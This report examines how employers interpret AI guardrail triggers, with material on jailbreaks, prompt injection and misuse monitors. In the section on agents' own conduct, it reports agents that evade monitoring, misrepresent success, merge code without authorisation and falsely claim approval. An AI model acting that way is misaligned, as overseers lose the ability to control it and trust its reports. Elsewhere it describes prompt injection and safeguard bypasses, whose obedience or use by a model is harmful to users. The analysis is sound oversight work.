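# Inferring user intent from AI guardrail triggers in workplace deployments

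## What guardrail triggers are and who receives them

A guardrail is an automated safeguard that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and can block, reroute or flag a request. Workplaces often have several running at once, some run by the provider (the company that supplies the AI model) and others added by the employer. A trigger is one instance of a guardrail firing, and a flag is a trigger, or a pattern of triggers, that goes to a person or a system for review. An employer that receives a flag may want to know whether the employee was careless, meant to break a rule or did nothing wrong. Direct research on employees' guardrail records appears to be scarce, so much of the evidence comes from comparable settings, such as organisations' programmes to counter harm by their own staff.

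In a hypothetical case, a software developer at an insurance company uses an AI assistant all day. On Monday she asks it how an attacker could exploit a known flaw in a piece of code, and the provider's guardrail blocks the request. On Wednesday she tries to upload a spreadsheet so the assistant can find a broken formula, and her employer's filter stops the upload because the sheet contains policyholders' bank details. On Friday she asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to repair a failing program. The agent tries to open a folder of passwords, and a permission rule stops it. A security analyst now has three blocks under her name from one week and must decide whether to close the matter or open an investigation.

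### The kinds of guardrail

The three blocks came from separate systems with different purposes, which a count of three hides.

Monday's trigger came from a safety classifier, a model the provider has trained to sort requests and answers into permitted and forbidden kinds. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, runs such classifiers in real time. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a help page on the company's most capable systems, states that they apply to all traffic, even from customers whose prompts the company does not keep. Some guardrails use a fallback, rerouting a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Providers also run slower checks over stored traffic, because some attacks only show up across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations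 of a prompt, hoping that one will get through.

Wednesday's block came from a data-loss filter, which searches what employees send for material that should stay inside the company. Nightfall AI sells one that connects to Claude. According to its *Configure Policies for Claude Enterprise*, the filter can detect personal, health and payment-card data, passwords and other secrets, source code, and any pattern the employer defines. Unlike the insurer's filter, it cannot block anything. It alerts an administrator, and the employer chooses whether to notify the employee too. An employee could therefore upload the same sort of file ten times and set off ten alerts without being told she was doing something wrong.

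Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists dozens of other products that draw on the same data. One vendor on the list, Dash Security, offers "intent-aware monitoring" that it says can distinguish real threats from false positives. So employers can already buy software marketed as inferring intent, but the listing gives no figures on how often it is right.

The permission rule that stopped the agent on Friday acted on something the developer never typed. Employers can set such rules centrally. TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, describes a single settings file that controls which tools Anthropic's coding agent may use and with what permissions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's always-on agents, with rules that the user sets and a separate check before the agent acts. Such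 a block may result from the employee's instructions or from the agent's own bad choice of action. Both providers acknowledge the second possibility. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions agents that engage in destructive behaviour autonomously, and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions agents that keep going after someone has told them to stop.

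### What a log entry contains

How much the analyst can see depends on which product the developer was using. If the insurer subscribes to Claude Enterprise, its security software can fetch chats, uploaded files and project contents through Anthropic's Compliance API. It can also fetch transcripts of coding sessions, including the agent's use of tools, through a feature still in testing. If the insurer built its own assistant on the Claude Platform, which lets software call the model directly, the Compliance API provides only records of events, such as the creation of an access key or the download of a file. These records don't include prompts or answers, so the insurer has those only if it saved them itself.

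Providers also keep their own records. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs, and the company keeps them for up to 30 days by default. A provider's records may not name the employee. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises companies to store an identifier with every call and to consider giving each user one. Companies decide whether to pass user identifiers on to Anthropic, which asks them to scramble the identifiers first to protect privacy.

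None of these records has a field for the reason behind a request. The analyst may be able to read that the developer asked how to exploit a flaw, but he cannot tell from that entry whether her manager had told her to fix it, whether she knew the rule on customer data, or whether somebody else was using her login. To find out, he has to check work tickets, training records and sign-in logs, or ask the developer.

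### The people behind a trigger

The developer may have been doing her job. Security staff run into this so often that Anthropic has a *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens the cyber safeguards for vetted professionals at three levels of access. Anthropic warns that even approved users may still meet refusals and blocks on permitted work. At a company with an enterprise plan, an administrator also has to assign the approved access to a custom role, because the built-in roles don't include it. A penetration tester, whose job is to break into her employer's systems with permission, could set off triggers for weeks because an administrator missed that step.

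Or she may have been careless, and uploaded the spreadsheet without looking at its columns.

A third kind of employee is curious and types a forbidden request to see what happens, with no use for the answer. OpenAI considers repeated probing of safeguards a habit of bad actors, and a curious employee's log would look much the same as theirs for a while.

Some employees know the rule and work around it to finish a job. For example, an employee with a report due at five might keep renaming columns in a rejected file until the filter accepts it.

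Some people who trigger guardrails do mean harm. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Together, the questions might point to a cyberattack, which is why providers want to read requests together. But the sequence alone does not identify an attacker, because the questions might equally come from a defender, who also needs to know what an intruder could do through the weakness and whether the company's tools would detect it.

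An outsider may also be using the account. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen enterprise credentials. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that such cases are hard to catch because each request made with a stolen key looks ordinary on its own. An analyst who treats those requests as evidence about the employee mistakes the victim of the theft for the person who sent them.

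The distinction between careless and deliberate misuse is too coarse for this range of people. Careless misuse means breaking a rule through ignorance, haste or inattention, without intending the breach or the harm. Deliberate misuse means knowingly using the system for a forbidden purpose, or knowingly bypassing a safeguard to achieve one. The employee doing legitimate work fits neither description, and the outsider is not an employee. The woman with the five o'clock deadline is harder to place. She knowingly bypassed a safeguard, so she was not careless, but she was trying to finish a report her employer had asked for. An employer that uses only these two categories will probably class her misuse as deliberate, along with a data thief's.

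### Degrees of fault

Criminal law has a finer scale. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US states, distinguishes four mental states. A person acts negligently if she should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk but is not, and recklessly if she is aware of such a risk and disregards it. She causes a result knowingly if she is practically certain that her conduct will cause it, and purposely if she aims to cause it. A person with no fault ranks below all four.

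The filter would have produced the same entry for the spreadsheet whatever the developer's state of mind. She was negligent if she never checked it for customer data and should have. She was reckless if she suspected it held some and uploaded it anyway. If she had seen the bank details, she knew she was sending them out. She acted with purpose only if she uploaded the sheet to get them out of the company.

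An analyst using the scale must also specify what the employee intended. An employee who dodges a filter to meet a deadline intends to break the rule, but may only be negligent about the harm that follows. The curious employee intends to break the rule but not to cause harm. Employers seldom need to prove a mental state to the standard of a criminal court, but a finding that an employee acted on purpose is incomplete unless it states which act or result she intended.

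### False positives, base rates and exposure

A false positive is a trigger or flag where there was no misuse of the kind the guardrail looks for. If the developer was repairing the flaw she asked about on Monday, that block was a false positive, even though the classifier had correctly recognised a question about exploiting software. Wednesday's trigger was not a false positive, since the sheet did contain bank details. But the filter had checked only the file, so the trigger doesn't show whether she knew the details were there or acted deliberately.

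The base rate is the share of all users who are deliberate misusers. If that share is tiny, most of the users a guardrail flags may not be deliberate misusers, even if the guardrail seldom errs. This follows from Bayes' rule for updating on evidence.

Exposure is how much a person uses the system and on what subjects, and therefore how many chances she has to set off a guardrail. The developer uses the assistant all day, partly for security repairs, while a colleague in payroll might use it to draft two letters a month. Three blocks in a week would be much stranger for the payroll colleague than for the developer.

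### Where the flags go since 2026

Who reviews guardrail triggers changed during 2026. Many companies in regulated industries had bought AI services under zero data retention, meaning the provider processes a request and keeps neither the prompt nor the answer. In June Anthropic stopped offering this as standard for its most capable models and began to hold their traffic for 30 days. Under that policy, as Anthropic describes it, a small set of approved reviewers at the company may read content that its automated systems have flagged, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Many customers objected to Anthropic's staff doing the review more than to the review itself. Banks, law firms and drug companies work under rules about who may see confidential material, and they already have staff who are cleared to see it.

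OpenAI was the first to respond, previewing Private Safety Processing on 19 August. Its automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, while the content stays either in storage the customer controls or encrypted in OpenAI's storage. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to take enforcement action. Elsewhere, OpenAI says it considers the severity of a violation and any past or repeat violations when it enforces its rules. These statements suggest that OpenAI could act against a customer based on little more than a category, a severity level and a count of violations.

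On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers. A customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. The flags go directly to the customer's staff. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the length of the window, which matters because an attacker might avoid detection by spacing requests out. The announced targets do not include ordinary data-loss mistakes, so the insurer would still depend on its own filter for Wednesday's spreadsheet.

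| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | The customer, if it opts in to its own storage | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form |
| Who runs the detection | Anthropic's automated systems | OpenAI's automated systems |
| Who reviews a flag | The customer's staff, if it opts in to fully automated review on Anthropic's side | The customer's staff; OpenAI sees category and severity |
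| Who enforces | The customer follows up flags; the announcement does not settle who may suspend an account | OpenAI decides on enforcement against the customer, which can appeal |

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice, where it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers have flagged. Images that may show child sexual abuse go to manual review regardless of the customer's settings.

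The change of reviewer can both help and hurt an employee. Anthropic argues for human review because a person can confirm real misuse and clear false positives. The employer's analyst is better placed to do that than a stranger at the provider, because he can ask the developer's manager what she was working on. But the analyst also works for an organisation that can dismiss her, whereas a provider's main sanction is to cut off access. The analyst also has more work to do. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said that zero retention moves the forensic burden but does not remove it, and that OpenAI's system detects misuse but does not replace a company's own forensic record.

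Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists appeals among the open challenges of such systems in the talk abstract for *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Under Private Safety Processing, a customer that disputes a decision can choose to show OpenAI the relevant content. That right belongs to the employer, so an employee who disputes her employer's reading of a flag has to take it up with her employer.

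Neither rollout was complete by early December 2026. Anthropic had aimed to make its system broadly available in the autumn, but its help pages still described general availability as upcoming. *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, Anthropic's request form, does not guarantee access. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the newest generally available models with zero retention for their own internal applications. OpenAI's system began with early customers. These included Microsoft and Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. By late November, OpenAI's developer documentation described two versions of the system, one with storage controlled by the customer and one with encrypted storage at OpenAI. The documentation refers readers to Appendix A of a technical white paper that OpenAI had promised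 for September, so the paper exists, and presumably at least customers can read it.

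## What sets off a guardrail and how it is tied to a person

An employee can trigger a guardrail without doing anything wrong. Providers set some guardrails to block requests that are probably harmless. In other cases, the triggering text may have come from a file, an AI agent may have done something nobody asked for, or a thief may be using the account. The trigger can still appear under the employee's name, and some employers run software that uses it to calculate a risk score, a number or level that combines several signals about one person.

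### Safety margins

Anthropic deliberately made Claude Fable 5's classifiers very broad when it released the model in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch because the model could have given real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Precision is hard because dangerous and useful biology overlap. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, so a question about that venom could come from a pharmacologist or from someone who wants to poison a person.

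In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Everyday questions about symptoms or lab results now trigger it far less often, while requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back. So an employee who triggered 20 biology fallbacks in July might trigger three in September while asking the same questions. An analyst who didn't know about the update could conclude that she had stopped asking risky questions, and that a toxicologist at the same company, whose count would barely change, had refused to stop.

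The cyber classifier, by contrast, became stricter. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. A developer's triggers may therefore have jumped in July, when the model came back, even if her work had not changed.

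Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this band of requests a safety margin. It made the margin for Fable 5's cyber safeguards much larger than at any earlier launch, partly because a person who finds a small hole in the classifier will often get only as far as the margin, where the answers are of little use to an attacker. This makes sense for a provider, since wrongly blocking a question annoys a user, while failing to block a request about a weapon could lead to deaths. But an employer who treats a block as evidence against an employee is using a threshold that Anthropic chose for a different purpose.

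Newer models also have safety margins. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists the kinds of request that Claude Opus 5.5 will not handle itself. The right-hand column below describes hypothetical employees who might make such requests for ordinary reasons.

| Classifier | Requests that set it off | What happens | Who might ask for ordinary reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Writing exploits, scanning compiled programs for flaws, penetration testing | Fallback to Opus 4.8 | A tester whom the company pays to attack its systems |
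| Biology | Dual-use work in virology, toxicology or molecular design | Fallback to Opus 5 | A toxicologist at a drug company |
| Frontier model development | A small set of tasks, such as low-level code for certain AI chips | Fallback to Opus 5 | An engineer trying to cut the company's computing bill |
| Distillation | Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Outright block | A compliance officer who wants the full reasoning for an audit file |

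The compliance officer's log entry could look especially bad, because it would be labeled as an attempt to copy a model when she only wanted a complete file.

Some triggers have no visible connection to the request. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report from Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. He reported that Fable 5 fell back on the first turn of nearly every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello". He added that the model had no files or code to read at the time.

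Employees may not know that a guardrail has fired. At first, Fable 5's safeguards on frontier model development made the model less effective without any notice to the user. Anthropic apologised and made the fallbacks visible after what the programmer Simon Willison described as a huge outcry. Whether an employee saw a notice matters to any later judgment of her intent, because she can't have ignored a warning she never received.

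### Content the employee did not type

Anthropic tells users that the classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads. That includes web search results, files, the model's memory of earlier conversations, and material from connectors, which link the model to other services such as email. Suppose a claims handler asks for a summary of her unread mail, and one message is a security newsletter with sample attack code. The cyber classifier may fire even though she asked only for a summary. The newsletter stays in the conversation, so it can set off the classifier again if she switches back to the stronger model.

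Attackers can plant such content on purpose. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions for an AI system in a document or web page, and the system follows them when it reads the text. Gray Swan, a security company, ran a contest in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 of these attacks on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least some of the time, according to the summary in Gray Swan's *Latest News*. An employee whose agent opens a page with hidden instructions could therefore have a log full of requests that a stranger wrote.

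### The agent's own conduct

Agents also misbehave without any attacker. Across 8,600 real coding sessions, agents seriously evaded monitoring in around 2% and seriously misrepresented their success in around 2%. Some merged code into the main version of a program without authorisation, and others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. If the evasion rate held at a company whose staff run 1,000 such sessions a day, about 20 sessions a day would involve serious evasion. Any resulting guardrail triggers could carry the name of an employee who never asked for the evasion.

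*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, which evaluates AI systems, covers 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. So an employee who says she had no idea what her agent was doing may well be telling the truth.

OpenAI has built a monitor for this problem that checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The monitor can stop the conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns developers that a flag does not establish that the user broke a policy, or even that the agent disobeyed. Its *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* gives users the same warning and tells them to compare the agent's actions with what they wanted.

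Employers can have these alerts sent to their own server. An alert gives a category and the identifiers of the request and response, but no transcript. The field for a reason can be empty, including when the customer has zero data retention. The employer has to match the identifiers to its own records to find out what the agent was doing and on whose instructions. If it kept no such records, it cannot explain the alert. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent instead of ahead of it, the agent may have deleted files before the alert arrives.

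OpenAI uses a similar monitor on its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system reads the agents' tool use and internal reasoning, assigns each case a category and severity, and sends suspicious ones to people for review. An employer that sees only the employee's log has much less information.

### Stolen credentials

An API key is the secret string that lets software call a model. If someone steals a key, the triggers they cause can look like the owner's, as with a stolen login. Even without theft, several people may share one key. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises companies to revoke a key promptly if they think someone has exposed or misused it.

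Risk-scoring software doesn't always separate an employee's activity from that of someone who has stolen their account. Microsoft says its insider-risk product can take in warnings that an account may be compromised, but only once their status is confirmed or remediated. Until then, the thief's activity may count as the employee's. Afterwards, the confirmed theft is one of the indicators that can raise the risk score. This is reasonable if the score measures danger to the company, since a hijacked account is dangerous, but it would be a mistake to read the score as a measure of the employee's honesty.

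### How often the detectors are wrong

Providers publish only partial information about their classifiers' errors. Anthropic's announcement reports an 85% cut in biology fallbacks but doesn't give the number before or after. The 99% figure for the new cyber classifier covers a single technique and measures attacks caught, not how many innocent developers the classifier also stopped.

Anthropic's billing rules suggest that false positives are more common for cybersecurity than for some other subjects. To disrupt coordinated attacks, the company charges for some requests that its classifiers refuse before the model has produced anything. It does so for biology, distillation and frontier model development, where it says its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026, but not for cybersecurity. Software and security staff are the people most likely to encounter cybersecurity false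 positives.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports a test of an earlier generation of these systems against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The classifiers cut the success rate of synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance. At that rate, a company whose staff send 100,000 ordinary requests a day would have 380 extra refusals. Fable 5 launched with wider margins, so its rate of extra refusals was probably higher.

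### From a request to an individual

When a company builds its own assistant on OpenAI's models, requests reach OpenAI through the company's account, so OpenAI can tell which company sent a request but not necessarily which employee. To distinguish between users, the company can add a safety_identifier, a string that stays the same for each user. OpenAI advises companies to create it by hashing a username or email address, which turns it into a scrambled code. OpenAI can then see when suspicious requests come from the same user, and the employer, which knows whose code it is, can supply the name.

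The identifier is optional, but if a company leaves it out, one user's requests can lead to colleagues losing access. Under the process OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, its systems sort requests by risk. If a company's traffic repeatedly reaches the high thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI stops the whole company's access to the model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out a similar rule for its cyber models. If requests carry identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the entire organisation may temporarily lose access because of one person's suspicious activity.

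An employer has a good reason to label each person's requests even if it doesn't want to monitor its staff, because the labels protect everyone else. The labels also create a record that lets someone use a guardrail trigger against an individual.

Mistakes at this stage can be hard to undo. When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier completely, and it currently has no way to unblock one. It applies such measures to suspicious biological and chemical activity. An employee blocked in error would need a new identifier, but OpenAI also tells companies to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Under the cyber rules, however, suspensions are temporary, and a customer can ask support to restore access sooner.

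An identifier's reliability also depends on the software that sends it. Developers have to pass it each time because it doesn't carry over between OpenAI's different interfaces or between sessions. If they attach it to chat requests but not image requests, the employee's image requests aren't linked to them. If a team shares one login, the identifier doesn't show which member made a request.

### The Belo suspension

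Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off Belo, a company with more than 60 Claude accounts, on 17 April 2026. Anthropic emailed Belo about a breach of its usage policy but did not specify the rule or the conduct, and the only way to appeal was through a Google form. Patricio Molina, an executive at Belo, complained publicly, and the company got its access back after 15 hours. The only apparent explanation was that the suspension had been a false positive.

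During those 15 hours, Belo had no way to tell whether an employee had caused the suspension. It could have searched 60 people's conversations, but it didn't know which rule was at issue, so it wouldn't have known what to look for. It would probably have found something odd, since 60 people who use an assistant all day will ask it some strange questions. One reader commented under the article that an employee might have been researching a crime novel or testing the chatbot's limits for a laugh. If Anthropic's system was wrong, a search could only have ended by blaming an innocent person or nobody.

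Individual users run into the same lack of detail. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes getting a cyber abuse warning during what the developer calls normal software work. The developer appealed and explained the project, but OpenAI's reply didn't identify the prompt or the rule behind the warning. An employee in this position can't defend herself to her manager, because she doesn't know what she is supposed to have done.

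According to Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, being blocked "does not by itself indicate a violation". The policy does forbid users to bypass guardrails intentionally without permission. Anthropic also reserves the right to limit or suspend access when it only suspects a violation. An employer could therefore have its access suspended even though no employee had broken the policy, so it shouldn't treat a suspension as a finding against anyone.

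### From a name to a risk score

Microsoft sells software, Purview Insider Risk Management, that scores employees. It combines signals from many workplace systems to find data theft, leaks and breaches of security rules, whether deliberate or accidental. One of its ready-made policies, "Risky AI usage", covers what employees do with AI tools.

According to Microsoft's documentation, a policy does not score an employee until a triggering event occurs. This is Microsoft's term for something that brings a user within the policy's scope, and it need not be a guardrail trigger. Microsoft's *MC1102774* (2025), a notice to customers, states that an administrator can choose AI activity as the triggering event, such as risky or sensitive content in Microsoft's Copilot assistants. One such interaction is then enough to start the scoring.

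After that, the software counts indicators, which are activities the employer has chosen to watch. For AI use, these include risky prompts, attempts to share sensitive information with an AI tool, and answers from the tool that contain sensitive information. Microsoft also counts such answers as risky behaviour, so an employee can receive points for something the assistant wrote. Administrators can also choose which AI applications feed the indicators, under a change that Microsoft scheduled for May and June 2026 in *MC1309841* (2026).

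Not every guardrail contributes to the score. Microsoft's indicator for serious data-loss alerts excludes alerts from Microsoft 365 Copilot, so a Copilot block doesn't affect the score through that indicator. But an employer can import detections from other companies' products as custom indicators for its data-theft and data-leak policies. In principle, it could import a count of another AI provider's blocks, including those caused by the provider's safety margins.

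Microsoft also lists the AI policy among those that can use a feed from the human resources department, or a scan of employees' messages, to bring people under stress into scope, such as those who have had a poor performance review or a demotion. Two employees could therefore type the same prompt and only the one with the poor review would get a score. Microsoft acknowledges that most people don't respond to such events maliciously. Its page on policy templates mentions only resignation and termination dates for the AI policy, so what an employer can use may depend on how it sets up the feed.

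The score depends partly on how many events occur in a day. In Microsoft's example for file activity, an employer sets thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 events. Fewer than 10 barely affect the score, while 30 or more tend to produce a high-severity alert. Employers can also switch on boosters, which raise the score for unusual activity on a given day, for senior or highly privileged staff, and for anyone with an earlier case confirmed as a violation. With this last booster, if an analyst wrongly confirms one case, the employee's next innocent trigger starts from a higher score.

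Up to this point the employee may notice nothing. Microsoft's *Deploy Risky AI and Risky Agents Policies* notes that the policies only detect activity until the employer turns on Adaptive Protection, which changes what a person can do based on whether her risk level is minor, moderate or elevated. Under the built-in definitions in Microsoft's *Help dynamically mitigate risks with Adaptive Protection*, one high-severity alert can put a user at the elevated level. An employer might then block her from saving or sharing sensitive data. The level lasts seven days by default and ends early if an analyst dismisses the alert, unless the employer has turned that option off.

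Employers can choose stricter conditions. Microsoft's quick setup requires three high-severity sequences of activity that suggest someone is taking data out of the company. It also starts the new blocking rules in a test mode. Some definitions group events, so ten risky downloads in one day count as a single "insight". The same activity could put an employee at the elevated level in one company and at no level in another.

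Analysts see a pseudonym by default. In Microsoft's example, John Smith becomes ANON2340, which the company says helps prevent bias. Since mid-2026, according to Microsoft's *MC1304292* (2026), analysts have also been able to read the prompts and responses behind an alert without learning the person's name. The pseudonym protects employees from an analyst with a grudge, but it also hides their job title and department, which often explain a trigger. If ANON2340 asks how to break into a server, the analyst needs to know whether ANON2340 is a penetration tester, and may have to get permission to unmask the employee before clearing them. Real names still appear in Microsoft's data-loss and access-control tools.

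Microsoft's *MC1200579* (2025) describes a separate policy for agents, called "Risky Agents", which has its own alerts and applies automatically to agents on Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry. It detects risky prompts to the agent, sensitive answers from it and visits to risky websites, among other things. Employers may have to add other agents themselves. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* tells administrators to add individual agents to a policy as they would a user, because agents do not inherit coverage by default. The software can then detect prompt injection attacks on the agent. If an agent is not added, the software may record a sensitive answer under the employee without recording the attack that caused it.

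### One document's path to a score

Suppose a claims handler at the insurance company types one harmless sentence asking an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise 35 claim files, one at a time. The first file includes a repair estimate from a garage. Somebody has hidden an instruction in the estimate, in white text, for any AI system to include claimants' bank details in every summary it writes. The agent follows the instruction in all 35 summaries.

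The insurer has chosen sensitive content in Copilot as the triggering event for its AI policy, so the first summary brings the handler into scope. If each of the other 34 summaries counts as one event, and the insurer uses thresholds of 10, 20 and 30, she reaches the top band within minutes. A person copying bank details by hand would have taken much longer to reach it. Because she has never had such an event before, the booster for unusual activity raises her score further. The software then issues a high-severity alert.

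The insurer also uses this policy for Adaptive Protection, with the built-in levels and a rule that blocks elevated users from sharing sensitive files. The handler moves to the elevated level. Sharing claim files is most of her job, so she can't do much of it for the next seven days unless somebody clears the alert.

An analyst opens the alert and sees a pseudonym, a request for summaries and dozens of answers full of bank details. Microsoft's *MC947048* describes this view, which shows the prompt and the answers in one thread. There might also have been a record of a prompt injection attack, but the insurer hadn't added the agent to the policy. The analyst therefore has to ask why a request for summaries produced bank details, open the claim files and find the white text. If he does, he can dismiss the alert, which resets the user's level.

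If he doesn't, he may decide that the handler was careless with customers' data and send her one of the reminder notices that Microsoft provides for accidental breaches. He may also close the case as a policy violation. She then has a violation on her record for a line of text she never saw. The booster for previous cases will raise her score the next time an agent opens a bad file.

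## Base rates and the risk of false accusation

The claims handler was unlucky, but an employer that acts on flags should expect to falsely accuse others like her. The number depends on the base rate, how many deliberate misusers the guardrail flags, and how many other people it flags by mistake.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 employees deliberately misuse its AI system. In a given month, its guardrail flags 90% of the deliberate misusers and 1% of everyone else. That makes 9 true flags and about 100 false ones, so about 8% of the flagged employees are deliberate misusers. The others include careless people as well as people who broke no rule.

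Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the person is a deliberate misuser than if she is not. Here it is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. The odds before the flag are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. Multiplying by 90 gives 90 to 999, or roughly 1 to 11, so the probability that a flagged person is a deliberate misuser is about 8%.

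The flag is strong evidence, since it raises the probability of guilt from 0.1% to 8%. The result is still low only because the starting probability was so low. Reaching 90% would require a likelihood ratio of about 9,000, so a guardrail that caught 90% of misusers could wrongly flag at most about one in 10,000 innocent employees.

The table shows what share of flagged employees would be deliberate misusers under other assumptions, with the guardrail still catching 90% of them.

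| Deliberate misusers among 10,000 employees | 5% of others flagged | 1% of others flagged | 0.1% of others flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 10 | 2% | 8% | 47% |
| 100 | 15% | 48% | 90% |

A vendor can measure the error rate, but it can't tell an employer which row of the table applies, and few employers know either. Catching more misusers would barely change the share of flagged employees who are guilty. If the guardrail in the original example caught all 10 misusers instead of 9, that share would rise only from 8% to 9%. Cutting false flags by 90% instead would raise it to 47%.

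False flags also accumulate over time. If an innocent employee has a 1% chance of a false flag each month, and one month's result doesn't affect the next, her chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. After a year, the company has flagged about 1,135 innocent people. Even if it has also caught all 10 misusers, they make up fewer than 1% of the flagged employees. In practice, false flags would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as the toxicologist whose ordinary questions trigger the biology classifier. Fewer innocent people would then have a flag, but some would have many, which makes repeated triggers harder to interpret.

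### Two claims that sound alike

In the example, the guardrail flags only 1% of the 9,990 employees who aren't deliberate misusers, but these innocent employees make up about 92% of the 109 people it flags. Lawyers use the term "prosecutor's fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from the 1% rate that a flagged employee is probably guilty.

A manager in a disciplinary meeting can easily take "only 1% of honest staff ever set this off" to mean that the employee in front of him has only a 1% chance of being innocent. He would be less likely to make this mistake if the security team told him that 11 of every 12 people it flags turn out to be innocent.

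People who know the mathematics get this wrong too. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson describes a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it. Axelsson admits that the result surprised him as well.

### Chunks, sessions and employees

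Published detection rates often can't be used directly in Bayes' rule because they count the wrong unit. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that the company Reflection AI built for its own model. The detector scores the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, for signs of cyber misuse. The researchers divided each recorded session, or trace, into chunks that each cover one request, action or explanation. The detector flags a whole trace if any chunk scores above a threshold. The researchers set that threshold to flag at most 5% of benign traces in a validation set. On separate test data, the detector caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.44% of benign traces.

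Dividing 93.1% by 5.44% does not give a meaningful likelihood ratio, because the first figure is a share of chunks and the second is a share of traces, and neither is a share of employees.

The difference matters most for people who use the system heavily. On 3,217 benign coding sessions from another source, the same detector at the same setting flagged only 0.56%. If the developer at the insurance company ran five sessions a day on 220 days a year, she could expect about six false flags a year and would have about a 1 in 500 chance of getting none. A payroll colleague who uses the assistant twice a month would have about a 13% chance of a false flag in a year, if the same rate applied to letters. At a stricter setting, the detector flagged 0.09% of sessions, but the developer would still have about a 63% chance of at least one false flag in a year.

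The detection rate for requests also can't be used as the detection rate for employees. An employee who makes 20 harmful requests gives the detector 20 chances to catch her, while one who splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces may give it none.

About 45% of the test traces contained something harmful. At that base rate, nearly nine in ten flags would be correct even if the detector caught only half of the harmful traces. In a company where one session in 1,000 was harmful, about 15% of flags would be correct if the detector caught every harmful session and wrongly flagged 0.56% of the rest. If it wrongly flagged 5.44% of the rest, about 2% of flags would be correct.

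The researchers also used a language model to label the chunks, and they excluded from the scoring any chunk it couldn't label consistently. Those are probably the ambiguous requests that an employee and her manager would argue about, so the published rates may be better than those an employer would see.

### Intrusion alarms and polygraphs

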